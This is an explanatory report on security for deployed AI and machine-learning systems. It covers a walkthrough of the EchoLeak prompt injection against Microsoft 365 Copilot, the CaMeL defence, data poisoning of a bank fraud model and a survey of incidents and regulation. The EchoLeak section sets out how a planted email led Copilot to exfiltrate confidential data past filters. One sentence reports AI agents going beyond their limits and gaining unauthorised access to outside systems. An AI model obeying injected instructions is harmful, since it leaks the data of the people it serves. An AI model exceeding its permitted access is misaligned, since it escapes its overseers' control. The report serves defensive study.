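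Rules and training greatly lower the risk, and they may be enough for a system that only summarises public web pages. They are a poor defence on their own for an assistant that can both read confidential mail and send messages out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that an outsider could use to steal whatever the assistant could read on an employee's behalf, without the employee clicking on anything.

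The attacker first sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could pick up the email along with confidential material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent the material outside the company.

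The most important failure was that Copilot did not maintain the trust boundary between outside mail and internal documents. It combined both in one input and wrote its answer with access to everything. Microsoft had other barriers, but each had a gap. Its filter for injected instructions missed the email because the sender had worded it as advice to a human reader. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but not those written in a less common format. The browser allowed images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could pass the request on.

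Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said no customer had been affected. The fix blocked this route of attack, but the underlying model still had no way to separate instructions from data.

### Limiting what the system can do

Developers cannot guarantee that the model will ignore a hidden instruction, but they can limit what the instruction could achieve. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who sends an email has no right to read the company's files, so an assistant that has just read his email should not be able to open them either. Ordinary program code outside the model has to enforce this, because such code does not follow instructions found in a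 document.

Applied strictly, this would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop an assistant from doing much of what people buy it for, such as answering a customer's email with information from an internal file. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed a system called CaMeL to keep more of that usefulness (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a user asks it to pay the plumber's invoice in his inbox. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model reads the invoice and fills in the two values, but it cannot use any tools. An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that wrote it never received the invoice.

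The invoice can still contain a false account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks the value against written rules before any action. A rule could allow payments only to accounts the user has paid before and require the user's approval for all others. A rule against sending internal material to an address taken from an outside email would block a theft like EchoLeak, even if the second model followed the email's instructions.

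On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The protection comes from the way the program enforces its rules, so repeated attacks should not weaken it, as long as the rules cover the action the attacker wants and the program has no errors. Writing the rules is harder, because someone has to decide in advance which data may go where.

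Many tasks also can't be planned before the system reads the document. If a user asks an assistant to "do whatever this email asks", the email determines the steps, and the system can only limit them or ask for approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations. Human approval works only while requests are rare enough for people to read them, because an employee who approves fifty harmless actions a day may not look closely at the next one.

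CaMeL also does not protect the content of an answer. If the user asks only for a summary of the invoice, CaMeL does not stop hidden text from making the second model produce a wrong one, because no forbidden action takes place. A false claim in a retrieved document gets through in the same way, and a user who believes the answer may make the harmful payment himself.

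## How organisations secure learned systems in use

Human approval, narrow permissions, file hashes and comparisons between sources each stop some attacks and miss others. An organisation has to choose among them, pay for them from one budget and keep them working as its models change. Over a year, the security team for the bank's fraud model does much of what any software team does. But it also has to protect the model against harmful training data, because shops, customers and analysts supply that data and so influence how the model behaves.

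### January: listing what the model depends on

The team starts with an inventory. For ordinary software, this lists programs, versions, servers and accounts. For the fraud model, it also lists each version of the model file, the records used to train it, the code that computed its 87 features, the training settings and the threshold in use at the time.

The entries need links between them so that, if a supplier of payment terminals reports that its records for March were wrong, the team can find every model trained on them, including models in other departments. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, propose a standard form for reporting AI security incidents that asks for much of this information. The form records the exact model, its intended use and the point in the supply chain where the weakness arose, which makes it possible to warn others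 who use the same component. A team that starts its list after a break-in may find that the intruder has deleted some of what it needs.

Few organisations review security risks beyond their immediate suppliers. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 15 per cent of businesses review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers and 6 per cent review those in their wider supply chain. Among large businesses, 48 per cent review their immediate suppliers. Reviewing only immediate suppliers would not be enough to catch a case like LiteLLM's in March, which began with a supplier's supplier.

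### February: ranking the threats

Security teams cannot defend against every attack at once, and specialists disagree about which attacks to address first. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics. A gradient shows how much a model's output responds to a small change in each input, and many academic attacks use it to calculate the most damaging change. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

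Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a security company whose model detects phishing sites, web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 the model was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The researchers found that most were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

They also question how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winners needed only 320 attempts but were the last team to submit. The third-place team needed 608 attempts and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal may care more about the days of work than the number of attempts, yet only three of the 88 academic papers on attacks and defences they reviewed gave any cost in money.

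The opposing view is that organisations would not notice attacks on the model itself. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that even practitioners who know about such attacks struggle to judge how secure their own models are, and that people who don't distinguish these attacks from ordinary IT threats may rely too much on ordinary defences. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 industry practitioners and found evidence that people get round AI systems in practice.

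The phishing data has a gap that supports this view. The researchers looked at pages that the model classified with low confidence, but a fully successful adversarial page would be classified as harmless with high confidence, so it would not have been among the 9,000. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues say in their presentation, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

An attack can be simple and still work only on learned models, and part of the disagreement comes from overlooking this. A job applicant needs no mathematics to hide an instruction in his CV, but the trick works only on a language model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could find adversarial examples by making random changes and keeping the ones that work best. Similarly, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks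 on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack on programs that detect network intrusions. The absence of gradients from the records is therefore weak evidence about how often people exploit what a model has learned.

### What the incident collections miss

Collections of incidents ought to help settle the matter, and they have grown quickly. Their sizes differ enormously, however, because they count different things. One of the few that concentrates on AI security is a set of 32 cases by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. Bieringer and colleagues compared it with others in July 2026:

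| Collection | Entries | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI incident monitor | Over 16,600 | News and research papers |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Software flaws that registered users submit |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | News and research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Earlier reports and anonymous accounts |
| MITRE's case studies | 31 | News and research papers |

The team cannot answer its question from the large totals, because they include more than actual attacks. Huntr lists flaws whether or not an attacker has used them. The AI Incident Database includes attacks, but also discrimination, misinformation and a fatal accident with a self-driving car. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that contributors fill in the database's optional fields inconsistently, so a search for one type of attack can miss some cases.

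Reliance on the news also skews the record of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases miss unreported cases and contain too many about large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, partly because so many people use its products and so many journalists write about them.

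The method of attack affects whether a case becomes public. A stolen customer database often appears for sale, and the law may require the victim to tell its customers. If a thief uses an adversarial example to get a payment past a bank's fraud model, the bank records it as one of nearly 600 missed frauds that day. The bank probably doesn't know that its model was attacked, and it has no reason to publicise the case.

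The evidence therefore shows common attacks more reliably than rare ones. Simple attacks are common. Phishing affected 38 per cent of UK businesses in the year before the government's survey, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. It still recommends preparing for attacks on models, because one success could do great harm, especially if the model can act on its own.

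For the bank, this is a reason to secure passwords, suppliers and servers first. Doing so also protects the model, since an intruder on the server can rewrite the model's weights. A smaller part of the budget should go on records and tests that could reveal attacks on the model's behaviour. Without them, the team will again find no such attacks next year and may conclude that none took place.

### March: deciding who may change what

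A bank that uses a learned model to detect fraud has to limit who can edit the model's training examples as well as its code, which any software company would restrict. When an analyst marks a payment as genuine, that label becomes an example for training the next version, so the analyst can change how the model behaves without editing any code.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of securing a model among eight roles, from the manager who sets the policy to an engineer who handles incidents. Data scientists build the model, data engineers run the pipeline, and others control releases. With these roles separated, a data scientist at the bank could read the investigators' verdicts but not alter them, and an analyst could enter verdicts but not release a model. In a small organisation, one person may do several of these jobs, which removes the separation between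 them.

A second check on a few verdicts can deter a dishonest analyst. If he marks 20 frauds as genuine each day and a colleague rechecks a random 5 per cent of all verdicts, the chance that at least one false verdict comes up for checking is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

After five days it is over 99 per cent. The colleague must still recognise the fraud, and the two must not be colluding. The check must also record which account entered each verdict, which will matter greatly in September.

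### April: releasing a new model

Every retraining produces a new release, even if no programmer has changed a line of code. The team first runs the new model in shadow mode, where it scores real payments but the old model still makes the decisions. Staff can then inspect the payments where the two models disagree. This is a more sensitive test than comparing totals, because two models can catch the same number of frauds while missing different ones.

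Next, the new model decides 1 per cent of payments, or 42,000 a day. A trial this small will reveal within minutes a change that makes an ordinary program crash, but a worse model doesn't crash. About 34 of the 42,000 payments are frauds, and the old model would catch 83 per cent of them, or about 28. If the new one catches only 73 per cent, it will catch about 25, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The team needs to wait for several days' payments and then another week for the verdicts on them, and a bad model may be letting frauds through in the meantime.

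The team keeps the old model and its matching feature code so that it can switch back. The model file alone may be useless if the new pipeline counts payments differently.

### May to August: watching inputs and outputs

During the summer, the team compares each day's inputs, scores and alarms with those of earlier weeks. It also monitors individual shops, because totals hide small attacks. But if it watches 10,000 shops, and ordinary variation sets off each shop's alarm once in 1,000 days, staff will get ten false alarms a day. They can make the test stricter, so that a shop's alarm goes off by chance only once in 100,000 days. That cuts false alarms to one every ten days, but a real attack then has to be larger or last longer before anyone notices.

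On average, about one in 7,000 approved payments is a missed fraud, so analysts who checked 1,000 at random each day would spend 50 hours a day to find roughly one a week. They would find more by checking payments with scores just below the threshold, but they would miss an attack that gives a fraud a very low score, just as the phishing study would have missed a confident mistake.

A change in the figures may also be innocent, because customers' habits shift and fraudsters try new methods. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a program still works as it did before. With a learned system, the team has to decide whether the model, the world or an attacker has changed, because each calls for a different response. The model should learn from new data as soon as possible if customers have changed, but learning from data that an attacker has falsified would give the attacker the result they want.

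### September: an intrusion

On 10 September the team discovers that someone has been using an analyst's stolen password since 1 June to mark fraudulent transactions at several shops as genuine. The bank retrains its model on the first of each month, so the July, August and September versions have learned from false labels.

Cancelling the password stops new false verdicts. The team could then fix an ordinary program by reinstalling a clean copy, but here the damage is already in the weights of three approved models, each with a valid signature.

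The team could go back to the June model, the last clean one, but it is more than three months old and was not trained on the summer's frauds. Switching to it may let more frauds through than the attack does. The team could instead keep the September model for most payments and send those at the suspect shops to analysts until a replacement is ready. It can test both options on recent payments whose verdicts came from other accounts.

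How much data the bank has to discard before retraining depends on its records. An analyst who reviews 160 alarms a working day would have entered about 11,500 verdicts since 1 June, or about 3 per cent of the almost 400,000 entered by all the analysts. If the bank recorded which account entered each verdict, it can discard the suspect 3 per cent and keep the rest. Otherwise, it has to discard the whole summer's verdicts or trust some that may be false.

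The replacement model also needs testing. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, noted that it was unclear how to confirm that a repaired model works as well as before and no longer has the same weakness. In ordinary software, a programmer can show that the line that caused a fault has gone, but a model made of 250 retrained trees has no such line to check.

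**Reviewing past decisions.** The poisoned models scored about 424 million payments in 101 days if the June model is included, or about 300 million from 1 July. Rescoring them takes little compute. Finding a baseline is harder, because the bank has no clean model from that period and has to train one. Even two clean models trained with different random numbers will disagree on some payments, so the bank could train several and review only the payments where all of them disagree with the poisoned version.

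If that leaves 0.01 per cent of 300 million payments, analysts must look at 30,000, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. They would start with the shops where the false verdicts were, and with the largest sums. This attack made the model too lenient, so cardholders have probably reported many of the missed frauds already. An attack that made it too strict would be harder to put right. A customer whose card failed in a shop may have paid in cash and forgotten about it, and no refund is due because no money moved. Finding the people affected would matter far more for a refused loan or a missed diagnosis.

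These measures depend on logs that reach back far enough. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer. Drawing on 23 experts, they propose records for AI agents, whose incidents can involve many steps. The records would cover what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used and which tasks it passed to other agents. They need protection too, because they contain personal data and business secrets, and an intruder who can alter them can mislead the investigation.

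### What organisations do in practice

Few organisations were ready to secure learned systems in 2020. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI important, but only six were prepared to assign staff to deal with attacks on learned models. Asked whether they secured their models, 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said no. (According to the study's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Some security analysts assumed that well-known libraries such as TensorFlow had already been tested against such attacks.

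Ten organisations chose data poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose software dependencies or the machine-learning supply chain, through which attackers reached many AI developers in 2026. The sample left out start-ups and contained mainly organisations in sensitive fields, such as security firms and hospitals, so others may well have been less prepared.

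Later studies used larger samples. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 practitioners. It found that the attacks researchers study do apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more knowledge and access than they really would. These findings give some support to both sides of the dispute over priorities.

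The most recent figures come from the UK government's survey, carried out between August and December 2025. It found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices for it, or about 7 per cent of all businesses. The share may be higher among businesses already using AI, since those only considering it have nothing to secure yet. A quarter of businesses, and 76 per cent of large ones, had a formal plan for responding to incidents of any kind.

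In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, only 12 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system in an emergency and tested it regularly (*The AI Security Gap*). ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour and 56 per cent did not know how long it would take. Some of those 56 per cent may have colleagues who know, but the fraud model would make another 175,000 decisions if finding them took an hour.

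Training in security may make people more concerned about these attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 people, some recruited at a 2023 security conference. The association was narrowly statistically significant for work experience in security (p = 0.035) and narrowly missed significance for machine learning (p = 0.056), so the contrast could disappear in a larger sample.

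Guidance on responding to an attack is easier to find than in 2020, when Kumar and colleagues listed it as one of the gaps. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free advice on software security, has since released its *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025), which covers generative AI.

### Which rules bind

Governments and standards bodies have also written down what they expect. Most of it is advice:

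| Document | Main demands | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and security, including against data poisoning and adversarial examples | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI (January 2025) | Thirteen principles, from design to the disposal of data and models | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
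| ETSI's standard EN 304 223 | The UK principles as more detailed requirements | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule demands it |
| Joint guidance on AI data security (May 2025) | Known sources, hashes, signatures, access limits and checks for changing data | Nobody |
| NIST's profiles and control overlays | Existing security practices adapted to AI | Companies may choose; US agencies have separate duties |

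Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these written as a general legal duty. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks "where appropriate", which leaves much to the provider's judgment. It also addresses the risk that systems that keep learning might take in their own biased outputs as training data. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the separate duty to report serious incidents.

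Article 15 probably does not apply to the bank's fraud model, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. But another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks since January 2025 to manage IT risks, test their systems and report major incidents, whether or not a model is involved.

The UK code has more guidance relevant to the bank's September problem. Under the code, operators should plan for recovery from attacks on AI and be able to restore a known good state, and developers should test a major update as though it were a new model. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard. A buyer can write that standard into a contract, which may give it more force than the voluntary code alone. ETSI is also basing a standard for incident reports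 on the form that Bieringer and colleagues designed.

The joint guidance from US security agencies and their partners in the UK, Australia and New Zealand treats poisoned data, the data supply chain and non-malicious changes in data as separate risks. The hashes and signatures it recommends would not have stopped the false verdicts, because those came from a real account, but its advice on access might have.

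NIST has adapted its existing security documents to cover AI. In July 2024 it published a version of its secure software practices for developers of generative models. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for uses such as predictive models and AI agents. Its first draft of a Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, covers both protecting AI systems and defending against attackers who use AI. US federal agencies must already apply controls from the general catalogue, so the overlays could affect them more directly than they would affect private companies.

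### Less time to repair

LiteLLM's engineers warned that AI tools help attackers exploit a flaw soon after its fix appears. If they are right, organisations that are slow to install fixes would be greatly affected.

Suppose the bank installs fixes every 30 days. If a fix can appear on any day of that cycle, and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the bank is exposed for an average of

10²/(2 × 30) ≈ 1.7 days.

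If attackers need only one day, the average is 29²/(2 × 30), or 14 days. Weekly updates would reduce it to 6²/(2 × 7), or 2.6 days.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the danger is real but doesn't measure the speed-up. Pustozerova and colleagues mention incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems, so AI agents can get into real organisations. The browser flaw in Ray points to the more familiar problem of slow patching. Its fix was already nine months old when the US government warned that attackers were using the flaw. A bank that installed fixes monthly would have had it long before then, without the rush facing a bank that waited for the warning.

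Learned systems are harder to repair quickly. A new version of a numerical library may slightly change a model's scores, so the team has to retest the model before it installs the fix. Keeping a test set ready can cut retesting from days to hours. If the flaw is in what the model has learned, the team may have no fix to install until someone retrains the model. In the meantime, the team can lower the model's permissions, block the relevant inputs or hand some decisions to people. Faster updating also conflicts with the advice to wait before installing new releases.

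Defenders can search their own code with the same tools before they release it. Whether this outweighs the advantage the tools give attackers may depend more on how quickly organisations can test and install repairs than on finding flaws.

### Do these practices reduce incidents?

No published study appears to show that following established security and privacy practices reduces incidents in learned systems. The nearest evidence is the set of 32 cases, many of which Grosse and colleagues trace to a failure to follow such practices. That is a reason to follow them, but the set contains only organisations that had an incident, so it does not show how many others ignored the same advice and came to no harm. The researchers also found little scientific work on best practice for direct attacks on models.

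A simple comparison of organisations with and without these practices would be misleading. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) found that the number of defences depends on whether an organisation has faced threats or expects to be a target. Attacks may therefore lead organisations to add defences, which would make the defended organisations look less safe. In the UK survey, large businesses are much more likely than micro businesses to have an incident plan (76 per cent against 21), but they also report more breaches or attacks (69 per cent against 42). They report more because they have more to steal, more staff to deceive and better means of noticing an attack, not because they have plans.

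Some evidence from ordinary software is encouraging. Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft introduced a formal process for secure development, the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of its database program. These figures compare different products before and after the change, and they count flaws rather than incidents. Zhang and colleagues tested their framework's defences against several attacks on a pedestrian-detection system. The results show that the defences can work in that setting, but not that an organisation using the framework would suffer fewer attacks.

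A convincing study would compare many similar organisations, some of which adopted the practices earlier than others, and count incidents the same way in all of them. If 4 per cent of organisations had a relevant incident each year and the practices halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 1,100 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to allow for better monitoring, which would lead the early adopters to discover more of their own incidents.
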